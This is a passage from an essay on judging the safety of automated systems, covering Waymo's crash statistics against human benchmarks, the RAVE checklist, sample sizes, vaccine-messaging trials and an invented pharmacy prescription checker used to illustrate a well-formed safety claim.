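Many crashes by human drivers are missing from the records too. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, partly to avoid higher insurance premiums. To adjust for this, IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human count in the safety figures on its website.

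The two methods give almost the same percentage reduction in injury crashes but very different numbers of crashes prevented. The Institute found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Over 50 million miles, the Institute's rates imply that about 60 injury crashes were prevented, and Waymo's imply 155. The percentage can be used to compare two systems, but weighing prevented injuries against the cost of a policy requires the number, which is much less certain.

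Empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Somebody was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the rate had been as high with empty cars as with occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with actual or possible injuries instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 over the same distance, so the reduction would be 66% instead of 75%. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

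### The same miles or the same trips

All these estimates assume that people would have driven exactly as many miles as the robotaxis did. This assumption is right for judging how well the robotaxis drive, but it probably doesn't describe what would have happened without them, because a robotaxi also drives to pick up its next customer.

Suppose Waymo's cars had no passengers for half of their miles, and every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car. The 50 million robotaxi miles then replaced only 25 million human miles, in which people would have had about 101 crashes. The robotaxis would have prevented 37 crashes instead of 139. If the passengers would have taken an Uber, the figure would be closer to 139, because Uber drivers also drive without passengers between trips. It would be lower if some passengers would have taken the bus or stayed at home.

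Waymo replies that robotaxis would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before they caused extra crashes, which understates its case. Robotaxis' injury crash rate is 82% below that of human drivers, so more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each mile people stopped driving before injury crashes rose.

### Waymo's newer figures and its critics

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, up from a little over 220 million at the end of March. They added about as many miles in those three months as the Institute's whole study covers. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Waymo publishes.

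| Type of crash | Expected from humans | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the Institute's is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the Institute's figure only to about 1.9, so the rest of the gap must come mostly from comparing Waymo with drivers in the busy city instead of the whole region. In Phoenix, the benchmarks are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the gap. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depend on a model of where crashes happen.

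The engineer Philip Koopman lists other objections in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026). The software keeps changing, so an average over several years may not describe the car now on the road. More miles are solving this problem. Waymo drives 50 million miles in three months, and human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, which is plenty for checking recent versions separately. Koopman also objects to human baselines from the COVID years, but this hardly affects the Institute's study, since Waymo drove 98% of the study's miles in 2023 and 2024.

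A better objection is that robotaxis may pass risk to other people when they stop or brake for no reason. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a cyclist swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a van, Waymo's total leaves out the crash. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they seldom stop dead in a traffic lane. There is some evidence on sudden braking, which should lead to more rear-end crashes. In the Institute's study, other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though a difference of that size could just about be due to chance.

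Waymo's statistics include pedestrians and cyclists, although *Autonomously Unsafe?* (Center for Auto Safety, 2026) reports that some critics say they don't. Waymo's website lists 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The Institute's study had only three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had, which is too few to support a conclusion.

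Waymo's record provides little evidence about other kinds of road. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and both sets of figures leave out freeways. In November 2026 California barred driverless Waymos from freeways after incidents such as an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock.

Other companies' records are even less informative. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that the federal database doesn't include mileage and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its own. The Institute found 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars. Their crash rate would be twice the human rate if they had driven 5 million miles, but half the human rate if they had driven 20 million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that such crash counts can alert a regulator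 to a problem but cannot support a comparison.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and companies that develop automated vehicles met in Washington to agree on how to do Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). The resulting *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations, five each on the quality of a study, its openness and how researchers interpret it.

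The most important step in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is to match the crashes included and the driving covered. Mismatches can be easy to miss. For example, robotaxis often need a tow truck after a minor collision damages a sensor, so comparing only crashes that ended with a tow would make them look worse than they are.

Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records follow its own cars, so researchers must count human crashes per driver to match. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If Teoh and colleagues had counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles, the human rate would have dropped to about 2.3, and Waymo's advantage would have shrunk from 68% to 43%.

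The checklist also includes reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A car that goes from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes has cut its crash rate by a quarter, while one that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 has cut it by half, even though both gained 250,000 miles.

When some bias will remain, the checklist advises researchers to test how much it matters or to choose assumptions that count against the machine. The resulting low estimate of the machine's safety benefit helps protect against a company's optimism, but it also understates the harm caused by keeping a safer machine off the road. A regulator deciding how long to delay such a machine therefore needs the best estimate and a range around it.

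Teoh and Kidd, who wrote the Institute's study, also helped write the checklist, as did employees of Waymo and Cruise. Critics therefore have reason to examine its rules closely, though the ones described here are ordinary good practice in road safety research. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a newer paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, proposes that companies publish their human benchmarks before their cars have driven many miles, so that they cannot choose the most flattering comparison after seeing the results. It also reports that the International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard that grew partly out of RAVE.

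### How many miles are enough

In 2016, it seemed that nobody could collect enough evidence of robotaxis' safety before they were in wide use. That year, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so 275 million miles was the distance required. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

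That test allows no deaths at all. To measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers need to see about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, so by the same method 125 million miles are enough to measure an injury rate like that of human drivers.

Waymo passed 125 million miles long ago and is now close to 275 million. But the strict test no longer applies, because at least one person has died in a crash that involved one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Nobody blames the robotaxi, but a fair comparison has to include the crash, since the human death rate includes crashes caused by the other driver. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's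 distance. The difference between three deaths and one or two could easily be chance, so Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

The Institute's study, Waymo's own counts and insurance claims over 25 million miles all point to large reductions in injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper argued that nobody knew whether robotaxis were safer than people (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). That is now hard to maintain for injuries on those streets, but the doubt remains reasonable for deaths and for every company that does not publish its mileage.

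In 2017, Kalra and David Groves used a second RAND model to estimate that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than people would save far more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Few of those lives would be saved at first. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent 1% of road deaths, or about 400 a year in the United States. The large savings would come later, because an early start would let the cars spread and improve sooner.

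Waymo's record doesn't test this argument, since its cars were already far more than 10% safer when they became common. Nobody has run a large fleet that was only slightly safer than human drivers. The model's weak point is its assumption that such a fleet could keep operating after its first bad crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. If a slightly safer fleet lasts only a year before an outcry stops it, the later safety gains never happen. This is a reason to start with a larger margin than 10%, but not to wait for cars that never crash.

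### How the human benchmark changes

A human benchmark depends on which year's drivers it is based on. American roads had 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1976, nearly three times the 2024 rate. A robotaxi twice as deadly as today's drivers would still have a lower death rate than the drivers of 1976.

Much of the recent change comes from systems that help people drive. Research cited by the RAVE checklist found that cars that warn of a collision ahead and brake automatically hit the vehicle in front half as often. In the Institute's data on two-vehicle crashes, people hit the car in front 0.43 times per million miles and were hit from behind equally often. If these crashes halved for everyone, the human rate would drop from 4.06 to about 3.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to 65%. Many cars already have such systems, so the real change would be smaller.

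Insurance data are similar. Waymo reports 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers overall, and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. For injury claims, the reductions are 92% and 90%. The newest cars must therefore have about 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Human drivers are getting better with help from machines, but they still have many more claims than Waymo.

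Robotaxis can also be compared with an ideal human driver instead of the average one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes an imaginary driver, also used by Waymo as a benchmark, who is never impaired and always watches the road. The researcher Noah Goodall has estimated crash rates for a similar "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. These are useful standards for a machine to meet, but they are the wrong baseline for counting prevented harm, because without robotaxis some of the drivers on the road would be drunk or tired.

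The benchmark can also fall if people lose a skill by relying on a machine, and this can distort a comparison. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without the software found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it arrived and 22.4% afterwards. Once the centres had the software, its use depended on the date of the examination, and doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is higher than the later unaided rate but lower than the earlier one.

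The software seems to help by about 3 percentage points compared with the doctors' later unaided work, but to do harm by about the same amount compared with their earlier work. The critics' objections to the study apply here too, and the true drop in unaided work could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the drop is real, both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The later one estimates what would happen if a hospital switched the software off tomorrow, while the earlier one helps it judge whether buying the software was a good idea. A hospital that used only the later comparison would credit the software with a gain that makes up for only part of the loss it caused.

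### Keeping a benchmark alive

Researchers have several ways to keep measuring people after a machine has taken over most of the work. All of them cost something.

One way to measure the harm a machine prevents is to introduce it in stages. Suppose a health ministry brings the prescription checker from the invented pharmacy case into a quarter of the country every six months, in an order drawn by lot. The regions still waiting then show how pharmacists perform without it over the same months. The average region waits nine months longer than if the checker were installed everywhere on the first day, which means about 225 extra errors at 300 a year. The staging adds no errors if the ministry couldn't have installed the checker everywhere at once anyway. The order has to be random, or at least unrelated to the risk. Waymo chose its own cities, so a comparison of places with and without its cars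 also reflects other differences between those places. The method gives no new information once the last region has the checker.

Another way is to have people keep doing a small share of the work alone. In the pharmacy case, a pharmacist could check some prescriptions first, and the checker could then recheck them before any patient got the pills. No patient would lose protection, and some pharmacists would stay in practice at checking prescriptions.

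Serious errors are hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose the country's pharmacists handle 40 million prescriptions a year and miss 400 serious errors, or 1 in 100,000. If they check 1% of the prescriptions on their own, they will miss about 4 errors. Because of chance, a count that small is consistent with anything from about 100 to 1,000 errors across the country. Checking 10% narrows the range to roughly 290 to 540, but at a minute each, that would take nearly 67,000 hours, or about 40 full-time pharmacists. The ministry could avoid most of this work by hiding dangerous prescriptions among the ordinary ones, but that would test only for the kinds of error somebody thought to hide. Pharmacists who know that a machine will check after them may also take less care.

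In driving, no second check is possible. A sample of human-only miles means real crashes, about 28 extra ones for every 10 million miles at the Institute's rates. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a New York Times essay in which Slotkin compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. That is a good argument against making people drive to produce statistics, but for now millions of people drive by choice, and researchers only have to record what they do.

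Using a fixed set of historical data takes much less work than keeping a baseline up to date. Waymo (2025) lists a file of human crash rates labelled 2022 for comparison with its own miles up to June 2025. If human drivers had become 10% safer since 2022, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. A baseline that is a few years old hardly matters when the difference is this large, but it would matter for a machine only 15% safer than people.

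Researchers can correct a frozen rate if they know how human performance has changed in places without the machine. If crashes in cities without robotaxis have fallen by 10%, they can lower the old rate by 10%. They need the original records as well as the final number, because definitions change. In June 2025 the federal regulator raised the threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles, so the newer totals can't be compared directly with the older ones. Teoh and colleagues could apply their own definition because they had descriptions of each crash, although companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them. Keeping such detailed records costs money and raises privacy questions, especially for medical records.

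Simulation lets researchers repeatedly compare a new machine with the same human behaviour without putting anybody at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each crash with its own system. The simulated robotaxi avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

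Simulating a machine in crashes that human drivers had can show only which of those crashes it would have avoided. It cannot reveal the crashes the machine would cause on the many more miles that people drove safely. Suppose a machine avoids 90 of 100 human crashes but causes 30 on trips that people complete safely. The simulation would show a 90% reduction, but the real reduction would be 60%. Researchers can also simulate ordinary traffic, but then they need a realistic model of how people drive. They will have to measure real drivers in 2032 to know whether a model built on the drivers of 2022 still fits.

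## Communicating safety claims and prevented harm

A health ministry may have a good estimate of how many errors its prescription checker prevents and still fail to convince people. Vaccine researchers have tested messages about prevented harm more thoroughly than anyone else, because they also have to persuade people by citing illnesses that never happened.

### Showing parents the disease

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested four messages on 1,759 American parents. One corrected the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, another described the dangers of the three diseases, a third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth was a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles. A control group read about feeding birds.

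None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would give the vaccine to a future child, and two of them increased false beliefs. Among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, the pictures raised the predicted share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. The mother's story raised the share who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. Reading about danger may have made parents more alert to danger in general, including from the vaccine. The effect of the pictures was only just statistically significant, but that of the story was much clearer.

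The correction persuaded some parents that vaccines don't cause autism. But among the most sceptical third, the share who were very likely to vaccinate a future child fell from 70% to 45%. This became a famous example of a message backfiring, but later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* used the same kind of correction and found no overall effect on intentions. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tested people immediately after a correction and again a week later, and none of its messages increased false beliefs.

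*Countering antivaccination attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015) reported a better result from similar material. Some of the 315 online participants saw a mother's story, pictures of sick children and three short warnings together. Their attitudes to vaccines improved more than those of a control group, and the improvement was largest among the people who had been most sceptical. Correcting the myth that vaccines cause autism had no more effect than an unrelated text.

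The group that read about disease improved only slightly more than the control group, by between 0.06 and 0.29 points on a scale from one to six. The middle of that range is equivalent to one person in six moving up one step on every question. Only some of the questions concerned plans to vaccinate, fewer than half of the participants were parents, and participants answered right after reading. A slight improvement in general attitudes could easily leave parents' plans unchanged, so the two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

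Frightening messages work to some extent on other subjects. *Appealing to fear* combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the danger, and when they had to act only once. For vaccines, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found that results varied by population and by vaccine. According to The Communication Initiative, only one study in that review measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

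The equivalent of a picture of measles for an AI system would be the story of a patient whom a pharmacist accidentally poisoned before the checker was introduced. Some readers might conclude that they need the checker. Others might become more afraid of pills, or of everyone who handles them, as the parents in Nyhan's study became more afraid of the vaccine. A ministry should test such a story on a few hundred people before using it.

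### Trials since the pandemic

*Communication-based interventions to increase COVID-19 vaccine willingness and uptake* (Iannizzi, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 49 randomised trials published by July 2022. Giving people information increased the number who got vaccinated by 23%, and telling them that others were getting vaccinated increased it by 28%. But information had almost no effect on whether people said they intended to be vaccinated.

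Messages changed behaviour more than intentions, which seems odd. The figure for information comes from only two studies, one of which included live health coaching. Many of the studies of intention showed people a short text or video and questioned them immediately afterwards. Personal contact can remind willing people to make an appointment without changing their minds.

Facts about an immediate danger can also change intentions. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that vaccinated Americans' intention to get the new COVID-19 booster rose by more than eight points on average after they were told, in October 2022, how contagious the virus was, that a holiday surge was coming and how well the booster worked. The increase was similar among Republicans and Democrats. After its prescription checker breaks down, a ministry could likewise announce how many dangerous prescriptions got through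 that week.

Changing the wording has achieved less. In *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Among Adults*, two new kinds of message did no better than standard ones at getting people vaccinated. *Vaccine communication*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies that found no overall difference between messages stressing the benefits of vaccinating and messages stressing the risks of not vaccinating. So a ministry can probably write either "the checker prevents 300 errors a year" or "without the checker there would be 300 more errors".

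In *Targeting Vaccine Information Framing to Recipients' Education*, a Swedish trial, neither emotional nor scientific information changed mothers' vaccination intentions on average. Scientific information raised intentions by 11.5 percentage points among the least educated Swedish-born mothers, but the trial made many comparisons across many groups, so this result could be due to chance.

Safety endorsements from authority figures can reduce acceptance. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* tested messages in which Kazakhstan's president, its Grand Mufti or its chief sanitary doctor called a vaccine safe. In the control group, 76% of parents intended to vaccinate. Each endorsement lowered that share by 6 to 7 percentage points, though the drop for the doctor was only marginally significant. The trial cannot show whether parents disliked the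 messengers or the word "safe".

Official wording can affect public attitudes even when it isn't attributed to a famous person. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary, the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports on an experiment with 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new version judged vaccines to be riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar across political parties. The new text expressed doubt that the evidence did not support, so the result is a reason to avoid exaggerating uncertainty, but not a reason to hide real uncertainty.

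Health workers can also correct a false claim without fear of spreading it. In a trial with 892 American adults who worried about vaccine safety, presenting a myth followed by the fact strengthened their intention to get a COVID-19 booster, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests*. Penn Medicine, whose researchers ran the trial, adds that none of the three formats they tested weakened that intention.

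### Telling people how often a machine is wrong

In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. They told everyone that the provider had been right in 82 to 85% of past cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% of the students signed up, compared with 26% when it was a computer. Because the stated accuracy was the same, the difference suggests that some of the reluctance to use the computer came from something other than concern about error.

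The mock jurors who judged a radiologist for overruling an AI responded to error rates, at least in the brain case. Stoeckel's survey suggests that just thinking about human bias first makes people worry less about AI, though the size of the effect is unknown.

Giving people good figures improves their understanding more than their enthusiasm. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed some people ordinary drug advertisements and others advertisements with a box listing how often patients improved or had side effects with and without each drug. Among those who saw the box, 68% chose the much more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who did not.

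In a 2017 vaccine trial summarised by The Communication Initiative, fact boxes did less damage than the other formats but did not make people more willing to vaccinate. The difference between the trials makes sense, because the heartburn patients already wanted a drug and needed to know which one to pick, while the vaccine trial was meant to change what people wanted. A ministry should therefore judge its published figures by whether they help people tell a good checker from a bad one, rather than by how many people come to like the checker.

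### Votes for relief and none for prevention

Politicians have little reason to spend money preventing harm that voters never see. In a 2009 paper, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation beforehand. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

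Their result could arise without anyone forgetting, because people who receive relief money know they got it, while many voters may never have heard of a stronger levee or an evacuation plan. If ignorance explains the result, better publicity for preparation could win votes, but the election data can't be used to test that.

In the pharmacy case, a minister who buys the checker prevents 300 errors a year but may get no credit for them, while a minister who visits patients harmed by its errors and promises a crackdown will be on the evening news. Regularly publishing the prevented errors gives the first minister evidence of the checker's benefit and makes it harder for the second to switch it off without explaining what would replace it.

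### Estimates of lives saved

In 2024, Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that vaccination against 14 diseases had saved 154 million lives since 1974, when WHO began its worldwide programme of childhood vaccination. Measles vaccines account for about 94 million of those lives. The researchers estimated deaths with the vaccination that took place and with none. For some diseases they simulated the spread of infection, and for others they extended existing estimates to countries and years those estimates did not cover.

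Readers can check whether the total is plausible without the models. About 130 million children were born each year over the period, or 6.5 billion in all, so the estimate for measles implies that the vaccine saved about 1.4% of them. Before mass vaccination, measles killed an estimated 2.6 million people a year, equal to roughly 2% of annual births. The lower figure for later decades makes sense because not every child got the vaccine and children became better fed and better treated.

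The check cannot show how people would have behaved without vaccines. Parents might have kept children at home during epidemics, and governments might have spent more on hospitals, either of which would make the estimate of 154 million too high. In England, whooping cough had become much less deadly for infants before routine vaccination began, so a model that kept the earlier death rate would count lives saved by better care as lives saved by the vaccine. Shattock and colleagues attribute only 40% of the fall in infant deaths since 1974 to vaccination, so they do allow for other causes. They leave out smallpox and COVID-19, which makes their total too low as a measure of all vaccination.

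Estimates of prevented harm can differ widely when it is harder to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. For COVID-19 vaccines, Oliver Watson and colleagues simulated how the virus would have spread without them and estimated that they saved 19.8 million lives in the first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied estimates of how many people caught the virus, how many would have died and how well the vaccine protected them, and arrived at 2.5 million lives saved from 2020 to 2024. The first estimate is about eight times the second, though it covers a shorter period.

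Such caveats soon disappear when people repeat a number. *Is this game the cure for anti-vaccination rot?* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Appel, 2025) states that modern vaccines have saved over 150 million lives, but the sentence gives no period or list of diseases. KFF's *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* cites the 2.5 million as the number of lives saved by the COVID-19 vaccine without mentioning the higher estimate. It also reports that 53% of Americans are unsure whether the vaccines have killed more people than the disease. Either estimate would settle the question for them, because both are far larger than any credible count of deaths from the vaccines. But the difference between the estimates matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on vaccines in the next pandemic.

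For AI, the gap between the Institute's and Waymo's figures for prevented injury crashes is a smaller version of the same problem. A company that gives only one total should at least state what it assumes people would have done without its product, because otherwise critics will supply a less generous assumption.

### The argument against promising safety

Shariff and colleagues argue that companies may harm driverless cars by promoting them mainly as safe. They didn't test this, but they give several reasons. The promised safety gains were exaggerated, and nobody could confirm them until the cars were already common. Even huge gains did not persuade many people in their surveys. Talking about safety also makes people think about crashes and leaves less room to promote benefits they might value more, such as a more pleasant commute.

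The most common exaggeration started with a federal survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators recorded the last failure before each crash, and in 94% of cases they assigned it to a driver. Companies and officials turned this into a promise that driverless cars would eliminate about 94% of crashes. But the last failure may not be the only cause. When a driver fails to see a pedestrian on an unlit road, a street lamp might have prevented the crash. The promise also assumes that driverless cars make no mistakes.

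In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety re-examined the same crashes. They estimated that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of them if the cars saw better than people and were never drunk or asleep, but otherwise drove like people. In cities, Waymo's cars have since had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is closer to the old promise than many critics expected, but the promise was unfounded when people made it.

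Broken promises may also hurt more when the product is supposed to protect people. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people awarded larger punitive damages to the victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to the victims of one caused by a refrigerator. Koehler and Gershoff call this reaction betrayal aversion. In another experiment, many people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

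Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected. The second leaves 100 unprotected and harms one person through a side effect. If a tenth of unprotected people catch the disease, and the disease is as bad as the side effect, 20 people suffer with the first vaccine and 11 with the second. Preferring the first therefore leads to more death or illness, and makes sense only if people have a reason to think that harm from the vaccine is worse than the same harm from the disease.

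A technology can survive this kind of betrayal, as airbags did in the United States. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags inflating in low-speed crashes killed more than 290 people, many of them children or small women sitting close to the dashboard. By 2017, airbags had saved about 50,000 lives. In the late 1990s, regulators kept airbags but openly addressed the deaths, allowing weaker ones and urging parents to put children in the back seat. Such deaths then became rare.

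The best reply to Shariff and colleagues is that their argument applies more to promises than to measurements. When they wrote, driverless cars had not covered enough miles to show how safe they were. Waymo's cars now have, at least for injuries on city streets. Regulators also need safety figures, whatever companies advertise, and companies can't correct a false rumour with figures they keep private. Shariff and colleagues are still right that a company with little evidence should talk about convenience rather than safety.

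In July 2026, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road safety offices, argued that driverless cars need "progress, not perfection". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins wants people to judge the cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a viral video or a single incident. That is only possible if other companies publish their mileage, as Waymo does.

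Adkins is too dismissive of single incidents, however. One crash is weak evidence about a crash rate but can be strong evidence of a particular fault, as the first 737 MAX crash was. A company should respond to an alarming video by explaining that incident as well as citing its averages.

### Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

For years Tesla published the average distance between crashes for drivers using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In the third quarter of 2024 the average was 7.08 million miles, compared with about 670,000 miles for all American drivers. The comparison made Autopilot look more than ten times as safe, but people mostly used it on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla also counted only crashes serious enough to trigger an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure included minor crashes that drivers had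 reported to the police.

The choice of roads can greatly affect a system's crash rate. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets, and drive half their miles on each, for an average of 2.5. A system that crashes exactly as often as people on both kinds of road, but drives 90% of its miles on motorways, will average 1.3 crashes per million miles. Its maker could advertise 48% fewer crashes without having prevented any.

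The researcher Noah Goodall tried to correct Tesla's earlier figures. Before correction, Teslas using Autopilot had a crash rate 43% lower than Teslas without it, but the difference shrank to 10% after Goodall accounted for road type. Goodall also estimated that correcting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. These corrections rest on rough data, so they don't establish whether Autopilot made driving safer, but they show that Tesla's published comparison couldn't establish it either. In November 2025 Tesla began publishing more detailed figures for its newer driving software, with separate rates for major and minor collisions. A person still supervises that software, so the figures measure the safety of the driver and the software together.

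Cruise got into trouble for its incomplete account of a crash in October 2023. Its robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's first public account described the collision but not the dragging. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. Staff meant to show regulators the dragging on video, but the internet connection was poor and nobody mentioned it aloud. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

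Cruise could not have defended itself with a good crash rate, because regulators no longer had reason to trust its records. Guidant's silence about its defibrillators did similar damage, even though the fault was rare. A company that quickly reports its worst incident in full therefore keeps its safety statistics credible.

Waymo publishes its mileage, crashes and human benchmarks, and lets outsiders download the data. This allowed the Institute's researchers to choose a different benchmark and get a different number of prevented crashes. But Waymo still decides what to emphasise. Slotkin repeats the company's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the San Francisco power cut, with no crashes or injuries. That is useful, but a city official would also want to know how many junctions the stalled cars blocked, for how long, and whether they delayed any ambulances.

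### A model safety claim

The pharmacy case can illustrate a good claim. Suppose the ministry introduces the checker to a quarter of the country at a time, in random order. In the second half of the first year, half the country has it and the other half does not yet. Pharmacies in each half handle 10 million prescriptions during those six months. The ministry then publishes the claim in the table. The table's last column shows whether randomised trials support including each line or whether its inclusion rests on judgement.

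| Line | What the ministry publishes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Pharmacists working without the checker in regions still waiting for it | Trials, in part |
| Dates | July to December, using version 3.1 of the software | Judgement |
| Conditions | Ordinary pharmacies only, with no hospital prescriptions | Judgement |
| Rates | 25 serious errors in 10 million prescriptions with the checker, and 100 in 10 million without | Trials |
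| Uncertainty | The checker probably prevents between 61% and 84% of serious errors | Trials |
| Harm caused | Nine of the 25 errors came from misread scans, which pharmacists seldom make. The checker also delayed 40,000 safe prescriptions, and pharmacists alone delayed 20,000 | Trials, with mixed effects |
| Who checked it | University auditors counted errors without knowing which regions had the checker. The ministry could not change their report | Judgement |
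| Withdrawal | A region returns to hand checking if errors exceed 10 per million for six months, or at once if a new fault would probably cause more errors than hand checking | Judgement |

A count of 25 errors means little without a comparator. The jurors' response to error rates gives some support for including one, but Longoni's students show that a fair comparison won't persuade everyone.

The trial of drug boxes supports giving both rates with the same denominator. "75% fewer errors" would also be correct, but it would sound just as impressive if errors had fallen from 4 to 1. From the table, a patient can see that the risk fell from about 4 in 400,000 to 1 in 400,000.

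Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported experiments with 5,780 people in which giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while expressing uncertainty in words reduced it more. So the ministry should write "between 61% and 84%" rather than "may prevent many errors". The range reflects only chance, so the auditors would have to describe other doubts in words, such as whether some pharmacies hid their mistakes.

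In a 2021 study of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openly describing a COVID-19 vaccine's disadvantages made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. For an AI checker that people will use for decades, trust probably matters more than quick acceptance.

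Patients need the figures for harm to judge the net benefit. If one in 1,000 delayed patients were seriously harmed, the 20,000 extra delays would seriously harm 20 people, compared with 75 serious errors prevented. Readers who saw only the prevented errors would think the checker better than it is. Publishing the nine misread scans could also help someone notice a cause that might be easy to fix, such as an old scanner at one clinic.

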